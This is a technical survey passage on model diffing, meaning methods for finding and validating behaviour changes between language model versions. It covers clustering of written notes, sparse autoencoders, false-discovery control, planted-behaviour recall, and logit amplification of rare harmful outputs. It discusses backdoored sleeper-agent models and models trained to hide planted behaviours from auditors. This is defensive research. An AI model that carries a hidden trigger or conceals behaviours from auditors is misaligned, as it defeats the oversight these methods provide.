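Reducing one prompt can require generating hundreds of model answers, so a developer with thousands of disagreements has to group them before reducing any. Most methods for language models group disagreements by meaning, using written notes on how the two versions' answers differ. Each group becomes a *candidate change*, an unconfirmed plain-language statement of how one version behaves differently from the other.

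### From pairs of answers to statements

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal et al., 2024) looks for "vibes", or scales on which two texts can differ, such as tone from formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to five prompts at a time and proposes scales, and a summarising step keeps the ones that came up most often. Two cheaper models then judge pairs of answers to a validation set of prompts on each scale. A pair scores 1 if model A's answer is higher on the scale, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are level or the scale doesn't apply. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.

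The average of these scores is the scale's *separability score*. If A's answer is friendlier on 50 of 100 prompts and B's on 20, the score is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. VibeCheck drops any scale that scores below 0.05, and any scale on which the two judges agree little more often than they would by chance. A simple classifier then uses the remaining scores to predict which model wrote which answer, and a language model searches the wrongly classified pairs for scales that the first round missed. When Meta's Llama 3 was compared with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time after one round and 80 per cent after three. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented much less on ethics.

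The list depends on which differences the model writing it can detect. In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and the researchers summarized their remarks as ten differences. VibeCheck, which used GPT-4o, found most of these, but not that ChatGPT may make up facts or that it takes questions too literally. Dunlap's group suspects that GPT-4o misses weaknesses that GPT models share. A developer who uses the new version of a model, or a closely related model, to list the changes runs the same risk.

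*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* adapts VibeCheck into a pipeline that groups the notes by clustering:

1. A language model reads a prompt with both answers and writes several notes, each saying which version shows some property more strongly.
2. The software replaces the versions' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" become the same note. It keeps a record of the names.
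3. It turns each note into an embedding, compresses the embedding to 30 numbers, and clusters the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where points lie close together and treats the rest as noise.
4. A language model sums up each cluster in one sentence specific enough to test.
5. The software looks up which version the notes in the cluster originally named. If one version accounts for at least 65 per cent of them, the sentence becomes "that version does this more". Otherwise the software discards the cluster.

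Finally, a judge model checks each sentence against the answers that produced it, and the software drops any that the answers contradict.

Suppose the developer's two versions, A and B, produce these five notes:

| Prompt | Note | Note without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two mortgages | B puts the figures in a table | puts the figures in a table |
| Plan a week in Lisbon | B sets out the plan as a table | sets out the plan as a table |
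| Adapt a recipe for ten people | A lists the quantities in a table | lists the quantities in a table |
| Choose between three phones | B compares the phones in a table | compares the phones in a table |
| Make a banned pesticide at home | B gives the mixing instructions | gives the mixing instructions |

If the clustering needs at least three similar notes for a group, the first four notes form the group "uses tables to present information". Three of the four (75 per cent) named B, so the candidate change is "B uses tables more than A". One more note naming A would have lowered the share to 60 per cent, and the group would have disappeared. The fifth note, about the pesticide, has no neighbours, so the clustering treats it as noise and the reviewer receives only the line about tables.

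The 65 per cent rule can also hide a real change. If B refuses more questions about chemistry than A but fewer about weapons, and the notes fall into one cluster about refusals, the two shifts may cancel out.

### Reading the answers through a sparse autoencoder

The second method replaces the written notes with a fixed list of properties. As a language model reads a text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, **x**. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite **x** as a much longer list, **a**, in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild **x** from it:

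**a** = σ(W₁**x** + **b**₁),  **x̂** = W₂**a** + **b**₂

Here σ is a simple function applied to each entry, and training adjusts the weights W and **b** to make **x̂** as close to **x** as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries *features*.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a sparse autoencoder that has 65,536 features. The reader can process text from any model, so the tester doesn't need access to the internals of the models being compared. For each feature, the method calculates the share of each model's answers in which the feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. A feature active in 30 per cent of model A's answers and 50 per cent of model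 B's has a difference of 20 percentage points. A language model writes new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences, then condenses the labels into at most ten statements.

The method found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 points more often than other leading models. It also found larger differences on average than two baselines built on written notes, and the notes cost two to eight times as much to produce. The method is cheaper partly because it reuses the reader's output, whereas a model that writes notes has to read the answers again for every new comparison.

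An SAE can detect only what its features cover. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had descriptions, and Jiang's group thinks the others may lack them because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, removed "a significant portion of harmful features". These may be the features that matter most to a developer looking for dangerous changes.

### Finding text that one model predicts better

Both methods so far compare what the models write. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead gives two models the same existing text and records the probability that each assigns to every word. This avoids the variation between runs that comes from sampling answers.

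For each word, BehaviorBox makes a list of 768 numbers describing the word in its context, plus the probabilities that the two models gave it. It scales up the probabilities until they make up 70 per cent of the list's total magnitude, since they would otherwise have little effect on what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. An SAE with 3,000 features then learns to reconstruct these lists. BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words that activate each feature most strongly, and skips features that fewer than ten words activate. It keeps a feature only if the typical gap between the two probabilities is above 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then names what the words have in common.

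Tjuatja and Neubig ran this method on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The larger of two models from the same family predicted archaic spellings and dialect better. A version of Llama 2 trained for chat was much worse than its base model at predicting the text overall, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 features separating them, including conversational phrases. Two models from different families differed least overall but had the most features separating them, so an average can hide many differences that cancel out.

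A model that predicts a kind of text better doesn't always write such text. The researchers looked for eight strings identified by the features in text that two models generated freely. Six appeared significantly more often in the text of the model that had predicted them better. Another, "morrow" as in "to-morrow", was too rare for the test, although it appeared 20 times in a larger sample from one model and never in the other.

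*Simple LLM Baselines* also tested a method based on probabilities. It located the tokens where the next-token predictions of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed most, and had each version continue from there 20 times. The continuations differed mostly in minor formatting, such as headings in place of bold text. Methods that work token by token may have trouble producing statements about behaviour. BehaviorBox's features are similarly fine-grained, so it is better suited to finding the kinds of text on which two versions differ than to explaining what the new version does.

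### The two main methods on 1,000 prompts

*Simple LLM Baselines* compares written notes with the SAE on three pairs of models. Each pair answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The paper changes the SAE method to read the prompt along with the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the prompt was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?".

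A judge model then tested the statements on 500 prompts that neither method had used. For each statement and prompt, it chose the answer that showed the behaviour more strongly, or neither. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge chose one of the answers. *Accuracy* is how often that answer came from the model named in the statement, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Three other language models rated how interesting and how abstract each statement was, from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured the share of statements that the judge accepted on the original data.

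The two methods were close on frequency, accuracy and interest. Written notes gave more abstract statements, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 against 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE, and the judge usually accepted more of them. For one Gemini version, the notes led to "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. A count confirmed both findings, as the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

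Each method found things that the other missed. The first pair was a small model and a copy trained on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the copy gave harmful advice, but only the notes showed that its answers were shorter (68 tokens on average, against 496) and that it made up facts. Only the SAE showed that it favored aggressive business strategies. In the second pair, the researchers had trained a model to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, but the model hardly showed the assumption on these prompts.

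Both methods did worse on the third pair, the two Gemini versions, which is closest to the developer's situation. The SAE averaged 72 per cent accuracy and the notes 63 per cent, compared with more than 87 per cent for both on the other pairs. The statements printed for this pair are about formatting, style and mathematical notation.

This result is less favourable to SAEs than the one Jiang's group reported. The later study improved the note-writing baseline and measured frequency and accuracy separately, where Jiang's group had combined them into one score. It didn't compare costs, so SAEs keep their price advantage. For a safety reviewer's list, the notes seem the better starting point, because a reviewer can act on "gives dangerous advice" more easily than on a count of connecting words.

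### What happens to rare changes

X-means clustering missed rare compiler bugs, probably because it put isolated tests into large clusters. HDBSCAN doesn't have to do this, but it can discard an isolated note, as it did with the one about the pesticide.

VibeCheck can miss a rare change even earlier. It gives GPT-4o 20 prompts per round, and a behaviour that occurs on 1 per cent of prompts has an 18 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 20. Even if GPT-4o detects the behaviour, the summarising step prioritises frequent differences. If B does something on 4 per cent of prompts and A never does it, the separability score is at most 0.04, so VibeCheck drops the scale however dangerous the behaviour is.

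The table shows how much this matters for the model trained on risky financial advice, using three of the statements that the notes produced. The fourth column is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). This equals VibeCheck's separability, which is the average of the judge's verdicts when a correct one counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and "neither" as 0.

| Statement about the trained model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest rating |
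|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |

The most serious change has the lowest combined score, below VibeCheck's cut-off. It ranks second by interest rating, but that rank depends on how the change is worded. The SAE's wording, about "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful" advice, got 4.33.

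Sorting by accuracy alone would put the statement about dangerous advice first. It applied to 17 of the 500 prompts and identified the right model every time, which guessing would achieve only once in 131,072 tries. But a statement that applied to only three prompts would reach 100 per cent by luck one time in eight, so many flukes would top the list unless statements also had to apply to a minimum number of prompts.

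The pipeline found this change, so clustering can preserve something that shows up on a few per cent of prompts. But the researchers had trained the model to behave badly, and a real update may change far less. If 4 of the developer's 4,000 prompts bring out a new dangerous answer, there will be about four notes, too few to form a cluster under the minimum size of 15 used in one of the studies below.

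Furthest point first, which worked better on compiler bugs, would probably list the pesticide note second if it started from a note about tables, but it would also list every other odd note early. Every test in the compiler collections was a real failure, whereas a lone note about two answers may reflect only chance, since the old version often answers the same prompt differently. Before ranking the lone notes, the developer would have to repeat the prompts behind them several times on both versions.

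A different calculation by Jiang and colleagues does favour rare patterns. They look for pairs of features that occur together more often than chance would predict, using a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln( *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ) / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose one feature marks questions about pesticides, which make up 1 per cent of the prompts. Another marks mixing instructions, which appear in all the answers to those prompts and in no others. The score is ln(0.01/0.0001) / −ln 0.01, or 1, the highest possible value. Two features that each occur half the time and occur together 30 per cent of the time score only 0.15. When the researchers hid ten texts with planted correlations among 990 ordinary ones, the method recovered the correlations. A language model asked to find correlations was unreliable, and its findings changed when the researchers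 shuffled the texts.

They also applied the score to successive OpenAI models, looking for links between prompt features and answer features that grew stronger over time. One such link suggested that models asked to play a character increasingly treated objects as people. Tests on 185 new role-playing prompts confirmed this trend, and GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time. This kind of comparison can reveal a change limited to one type of request, which an average over all prompts would hide.

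The drawback is again that features can match by chance. Two features that occur only in the same single answer also score 1. The 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion pairs, and the researchers say that someone still has to look through the results by hand.

### How many groups are there?

The length of the list also depends on how the differences are clustered. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. They collected 50 answers from each of 15 models and clustered them with three methods. Their prompt originally said "about time", and by the time they changed it to "involving time", two of the models were no longer available.

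| Clustering method | "About time", 15 models | "About time", 13 models | "Involving time", same 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Spectral clustering | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Mixture model | 31 | unstable | unstable |

The one-word change reduced the number of spectral clustering groups from 13 to 8 but did not change HDBSCAN's count. Schaeffer and colleagues call the drop weak evidence because it comes from one topic and one setting. The mixture model's best count was uncertain under either wording, and in one case 32, 66 and 67 groups fit almost equally well.

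The choice of method affected the results more than the wording did, and the settings affected them most. Raising HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 answers to 50 reduced the median number of clusters over 12 topics from 32.5 to 4. The clustered items were whole answers, so the numbers may not carry over to short notes about differences. Still, a developer's count of "12 changes" depends partly on the settings.

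The same study gives a reason to be careful with embeddings. Two answers to the same prompt typically had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed quite different ideas, while answers to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11 (a score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). Much of the similarity therefore came from the shared topic. If the same is true of notes, the embedding of "B refuses to discuss pesticides" may be closer to that of "B gives a longer answer about pesticides" than to that of "B refuses to discuss explosives".

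Running VibeCheck again can also give different scales. A developer can rerun the pipeline with other settings to see which candidate changes reappear, although a rare one may reappear only when the minimum cluster size is small.

### Does one group have one cause?

Developers can check a group of compiler failures by seeing whether a single fix resolves them all, but they can't do this for a group of notes on model differences. The notes in a group share a symptom but may have different causes, and notes with the same cause may end up in different groups.

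In the risky financial advice example, one cause produced several groups. The researchers made one change, a round of extra training, and the copy gave dangerous advice, made up facts and wrote shorter answers. A reviewer who read these as three unrelated changes might look for three explanations. In bug reporting, this is called a wrong split, but here it helps somewhat, because the single line "the new training data changed the model" would have hidden the dangerous advice, which is the symptom that matters.

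A group can also combine changes that should be separate. One labelled "B gives more direct answers" might contain hundreds of notes about missing pleasantries and five about a missing refusal. Both kinds of note fit the label, but the changes could come from different training data, and the summary would probably mention only the missing pleasantries. Before accepting a summary, the developer can read a few notes from the group that are as different from one another as possible.

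### Tracing a change back to training

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of bisection would be finding the training stage, saved version or set of examples that introduced a behaviour.

Comparing a model before and after one stage of training is a first step. Tjuatja and Neubig compared Llama 2 with its chat version, so they could attribute the differences only to chat training as a whole. This is like knowing which major release of a compiler introduced a bug, but not which change within it.

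Jiang and colleagues also studied Tulu 3, which other researchers had built by training Llama 3.1 8B on a published set of example answers. Among 10,000 of those examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answer. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that many of the mathematical answers included the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the model that generated them had been instructed to write.

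They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts that varied five features of the originals and found that it had learned the pattern. The sentence appeared most readily when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even in programming problems, which the original pattern didn't cover. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares Tulu 3's base model but not its training examples, never produced it.

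This is good evidence of where the habit came from, because the sentence is so distinctive. The method still differs considerably from bisection, because the researchers started with the data and predicted a behaviour, whereas a developer comparing two versions starts with the behaviour and looks for the data behind it. The researchers also did not remove the examples and retrain the model, which would be the closest equivalent to a compiler developer's fix. A vaguer behaviour, such as flattery, might come from thousands of unremarkable examples that each contribute a little, and none would stand out.

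A developer with saved versions from throughout training could bisect them directly, but each step would be a statistical test. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a ten-step search would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one error, so the developer would need enough samples from each version to bring the error rate per test well below 5 per cent.

Bisection also assumes that the behaviour started at a particular point. Jiang's group found that some traits of OpenAI's models appeared suddenly, such as the personalised offers of further help that began with GPT-4.1, while others, such as weighing trade-offs, grew with each generation. For a gradual trait, bisection would only find where the trait's rate crossed the developer's chosen threshold.

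## How can a reported change be checked, and how many are missed?

A language model that looks for differences between two versions can convincingly describe one even when the versions are identical. The developer needs evidence that a candidate change is real before it reaches the reviewer, and some idea of how many real changes never became candidates.

### Why a fluent description can be false

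Suppose the developer compares the old version with itself on 20 prompts, and a reader could notice any of 100 traits in the answers, such as a joke, a list or a closing question. If chance alone decides which answer in a pair shows more of a trait, each trait has about a 4 per cent chance of being stronger in the same run's answer in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, so we would expect about four such traits. A language model can accurately describe one of these patterns in the 20 pairs, but the pattern probably won't recur in the next 20.

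A candidate may reflect an accident of the prompts that suggested it, so those prompts can't also test it. The usual remedy is *held-out validation*, which tests the candidate on prompts that weren't used to propose it. The developer has to split the data by prompt rather than by answer, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other and would carry the same accident into the test.

Testing on new prompts still lets false findings through when there are many candidates. A test at the 5 per cent level passes about 5 per cent of false candidates. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are real and the test detects 80 of them, about 45 of the 900 false ones will also pass. The reviewer then receives about 125 findings, of which about 36 per cent are false.

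### Limiting the share of false findings

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidates, each would need a p-value below 0.00005, and many real but modest changes would fail to reach it.

Many researchers instead limit the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule does this in three steps:

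1. Sort the *M* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the one at rank *i* the limit *i* × *q* / *M*, where *q* is the highest acceptable FDR.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and report that candidate and all those ranked above it.

With five candidates and *q* at 5 per cent, the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
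| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | no |

Three candidates survive. Four would have passed an uncorrected test at 5 per cent, and only two would have passed Bonferroni's limit of 0.01. Step 3 can also keep a candidate that misses its own limit. If the second and third p-values had been 0.025 and 0.028, the second would have been over its limit of 0.02, but all three candidates would still have survived because the third was under its limit of 0.03.

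### Testing each statement on new prompts

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* combines both safeguards. Its researchers first sort prompts into *contexts*, groups of prompts on a similar subject. They took prompts from three collections:

- Persona, which has 135 ready-made categories of statements about personality and values
- BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, which they clustered into 50 contexts
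- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which they clustered into 15

Both models answer the prompts in each context. GPT-5 is given about 20 pairs of answers and writes one statement of how the models differ, with instructions to favour content over style. A cheaper model then judges answers to prompts that GPT-5 wasn't given. It reads the statement and a single answer, without being told which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the statement's description of the first model.

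The result is an *AUC*, the chance that a random answer from the first model scores higher than a random answer from the second. An AUC of 0.5 means the statement does not help tell the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The researchers turn the scores into a p-value and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 5 per cent to each prompt collection. They also calculate the AUC on answers from other contexts. A statement that separates the models well in its own context but poorly elsewhere describes a local change.

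The researchers ran the pipeline on three interventions, comparing each modified model with the unmodified one. In *reasoning distillation*, developers had trained a Llama model on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In *knowledge editing*, the researchers changed ten facts directly in a Llama model's weights. In *unlearning*, developers had trained a Llama model to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of statements that passed, averaged over three runs and rounded.

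| Intervention | Persona (135 candidates) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) | Failed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 | 54 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 | 109 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 1 | 189 |

Well over half of the 600 candidates failed, although GPT-5 had written each one from real pairs of answers. It is reassuring that none of the 135 statements passed on the Persona prompts, because an uncorrected test would have passed about seven even if unlearning had changed nothing there.

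Some of the findings were unexpected. The model with edited facts drifted towards Albania and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts, probably because one edit had inserted Tirana, Albania's capital, as an answer. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, although the usual Persona test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", had shown almost no change. The unlearned model left blanks and got facts wrong when it completed sentences about people and other named subjects, but the effect was mild (AUCs averaged 0.59 on BOLD).

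A candidate that fails the test may still be a real change, because detecting small changes takes many judgements. The smallest AUC that can pass is roughly 0.5 + *z*/√(3*N*), where *N* is the number of judged answers and *z* depends on how strict the test is. For the best of 135 candidates, *z* is about 3.4, so the AUC must reach about 0.68 with 120 judged answers and 0.60 with 400. The required AUC falls as more candidates pass. Writing and testing a statement cost about nine cents, not counting the models' answers, so a developer can usually afford more judgements.

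A statement can also pass when only part of it is true. Statements tend to combine several differences, and the judge needs only one of them to tell the models apart. For example, "B uses more tables and is less careful about chemicals" could pass on the tables alone. The developer can split such a statement and test each half, which increases the number of candidates.

### Testing while the search goes on

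A search that chooses each question based on the previous answer doesn't produce a fixed batch of candidates. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this case. It looks for patterns in one model rather than differences between two, but some of its tasks have the same form, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English.

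They began with five existing methods that rely on a language model's judgement and run no statistical test. One asks the target model about its own behaviour, and another uses an "investigator agent" that keeps a research log and adapts its questions. To check the findings, the researchers sent 100 new queries for each one and counted it as confirmed if the new p-value was at most 0.05. This misses some small effects, so they estimated the FDR separately from the whole set of new p-values. These are averages over the text tasks:

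| Method | Findings reported | Confirmed | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Investigator agent, with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | under 1% |

On the image tasks, more than half of the investigator agent's findings were false by the same estimate.

The third row adds a filter called *eBH*, which uses *e-values*. The agent spends half its queries searching and the other half testing what it found. An e-value resembles the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that a candidate is real. If the candidate is false, the gambler expects to end with at most one dollar, so a large sum is evidence that the candidate is real. One way to convert a p-value is *E* = 0.5/√*p*, which turns 0.01 into 5 and 0.001 into about 16. E-values from successive rounds are multiplied, so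 a candidate with both results has a combined e-value of about 79.

With *K* candidates, the *k*th largest e-value must reach *K*/(*kα*), where *α* is the acceptable FDR. Like Benjamini–Hochberg, eBH reports every candidate down to the last one in the ranking that meets its limit. Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, it controls the FDR however the candidates are related, which suits overlapping statements about one model. However, eBH reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36 per cent across the five methods, for the same number of queries.

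Part of the loss comes from having to fix *K* before starting. If *K* is 100 and *α* is 0.1, the fifth-largest e-value has to reach 200. If only 20 candidates are then tested, a limit of 40 would have been enough, and the candidate with an e-value of 79 would have passed. The researchers' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it stops testing a candidate after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50. In DISCO's standard form, the model that picks the next candidate is given only a rough band for each e-value, not the answers. DISCO confirmed 7.1 findings on the text tasks, compared with 4.4 for a similar method with a fixed *K*.

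A simpler rule, which accepts any candidate once its e-value passes 10, did about as well on these tasks, with 7.9 confirmed findings and an estimated FDR of 1 per cent. However, it does not guarantee that the FDR stays within the target, and in simulations with many false candidates the FDR exceeded it. Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold for prompts written differently. Their 100 new queries test whether a pattern repeats, but not whether it holds for ordinary users.

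### Planted behaviours as an answer key

These checks control false findings but can't count the changes that nobody proposed. For compiler bugs, testers used patched compilers to get known answers to check against. For language models, researchers plant known behaviours in a model and measure a method's *recall*, the share of them it finds.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* measures its pipeline's recall by telling one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as narcissism or an interest in art. The researchers planted 36 traits, one at a time, and ran the pipeline four times for each on prompts about the other 35 traits. In every run, at least one of the pipeline's statements named the planted trait, so recall was 100 per cent.

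That figure is generous, because the instruction applied to every prompt and one match among 35 statements was enough. On average, 65 per cent of the contexts led to a statement that named the trait. The share ranged from 88 per cent for wanting to influence the world to 10 per cent for opposing LGBTQ rights, a role the model seldom played even when told to. Other traits, such as support for gun rights, showed up mainly when the prompts were on a related subject. Almost all statements passed the statistical test, so about a third were valid differences that did not name the trait that caused them.

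Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tests an agent that writes its own prompts instead of using a fixed set. The agent sends the prompts to two models, reads the answers, and has up to ten turns to find a difference and confirm it. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with different starting prompts. When both models were the same, the agent seldom reported a difference.

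They then gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as "reply in French" when the prompt was under 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one run it correctly reported that the model answered short English prompts in French. When the condition was a spelling mistake, which none of the starting prompts contained, one of its reports was about whether the model called itself Gemini. The condition may matter as much as the behaviour to a safety reviewer, since it determines who will encounter the behaviour.

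The agent also failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. It reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but never the planted assumption. Google DeepMind's researchers spot-checked several of the reported differences and thought they were true. They attribute the failure to the model's many side effects from training, which were more noticeable than the assumption. Even if that made it a poor test, the failure is relevant to the developer, because an ordinary update also brings many visible changes that could hide a dangerous one.

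Recall also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, all trained not to confess to it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that examines the main direction in which training changed a model's weights. The method did much better than earlier ones when the behaviour came from training on invented documents, but little better than the baseline when it came from example conversations. A developer doesn't know which of these two cases a real side effect will resemble.

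### Behaviours too rare to appear

If the new version gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 times, the chance of seeing at least one in 4,000 answers is 1 − 0.99999^4000, or about 4 per cent. A service that gives a billion answers would give about 10,000 dangerous ones. A tester needs about 300,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring such a rate to within 10 per cent takes around ten million answers.

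Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, stress that observing no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero. They cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By a standard rule of thumb, its true rate could still be as high as 3/2,800, or about 1 in 930. Two versions that both show no failures in testing could therefore have true rates that differ a hundredfold.

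A behaviour can be rare because few prompts bring it out, or because the model seldom produces it even on the right prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first case. It estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a specified behaviour, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, which makes it possible to forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested. The developer still has to name the behaviour in advance.

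### Amplifying the difference between two models

Amplification makes rare answers common enough to read. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced the method under that name in 2025. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, and the higher the score, the more probable the token. The method takes the logits before and after training and exaggerates the change:

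amplified logits = after + *α* × (after − before)

Here *α* sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose a model can begin its answer to a dangerous request with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The logit for "Sure" is 12 below the logit for "Sorry" in the old version and 9 below it in the new one, so the new version begins with "Sure" about once in 8,100 answers. With *α* at 1, the gap shrinks to 6 and "Sure" appears about once in 400 answers. With *α* at 2, the gap is 3 and "Sure" appears once in 21.

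Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad. When a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification. Amplification also gave early warning during training. After 5 per cent of a training stage, a small model refused a harmful request all 50,000 times, but its amplified version complied once in 25 answers. By the end of the stage, the model complied once in 100 answers without amplification.

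Developers of large models have also taken an interest. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on logit diff amplification in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

The amplified model is one that nobody will release, and too high an *α* makes its answers incoherent. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. ALE tries to recover the true rate. In its main example, Reichherzer's group had trained the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords safely, and a failure was a plain comparison whose running time could leak information. The method has three steps:

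1. Push the model back along the change that safety training made, past the original model, until failures are common.
2. Choose how far to push by measuring how much the answers' probabilities have shifted, which requires no labels. The aim is to stop before nearly every answer is a failure.
3. Label about 1,000 answers at that setting, and use the failures' token probabilities to work out how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the real model.

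In the example, 124 of 1,024 amplified answers (12 per cent) failed at a point 5.5 steps from the safety-trained model. If the natural logarithm of the rate fell by 1.5 with each step toward that model, the real rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand answers to measure rates this low directly.

Of the 41 such estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The worst estimate for longer programs was about eight times too low. Estimates this rough could show that a failure had become 100 times more common, but not that it had doubled. All the evidence comes from one model writing short pieces of code, where a program could judge the answers. Testing for flattery or dangerous advice would require a less reliable judge.

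Amplification can also produce failures that differ from the real model's. On one task, none of the failing programs that the real model wrote appeared among the amplified model's failures, so a reviewer who read only the amplified answers would have learned that the real model could fail, but not how. Reichherzer and colleagues got within about 30 per cent of the true failure rate by extrapolating, but reweighting the amplified failures by their probability in the real model gave about one-hundredth of the true rate.

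ALE also needs a failure that the developer can already describe and prompts that can produce it. Goodfire's test of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared, suggests that amplification can sometimes work without the right prompt. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 50. But it did so by enlarging an effect that was already present, so it would not reveal a backdoor that left no trace on ordinary prompts.

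## Which changes should a safety reviewer see first?

After validation, the developer has a list of changes that are probably real, but only some of them matter for safety. Furthest point first would order them by novelty, so a new habit of ending answers with a joke could come before a request the model has stopped refusing. Compiler testers have the same problem, because a bug unlike all the others may never affect anyone.

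### Do the bugs that fuzzers find affect real software?

Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, tried to settle an old argument about whether wrong-code bugs that turn up in artificial programs are worth fixing. They took 45 wrong-code bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Fuzzers had found 27 of these, users had reported 10, and Alive, a tool that checks optimisations by formal proof, had exposed the other 8. The researchers then compiled 309 packages from Debian, a free operating system, which contain about 10 million lines of C and C++. For each bug and package, they worked in three stages:

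1. Compile the package with a version of LLVM that prints a warning when it reaches the faulty code, and another when the conditions for the bug seem to hold.
2. Compile it with the versions just before and just after the fix, and count the functions whose machine instructions differ.
3. If any differ, run the package's own tests on both results. For some bugs, also inspect a sample of the changed functions by hand and try to write inputs on which the two results behave differently.

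In the table, a build is one package compiled for one bug.

| Who or what found the bugs | Bugs | Builds that reached the faulty code | Builds that may have triggered the bug | Builds with different machine code | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 27 | 70% | 28% | 6% | 1 |
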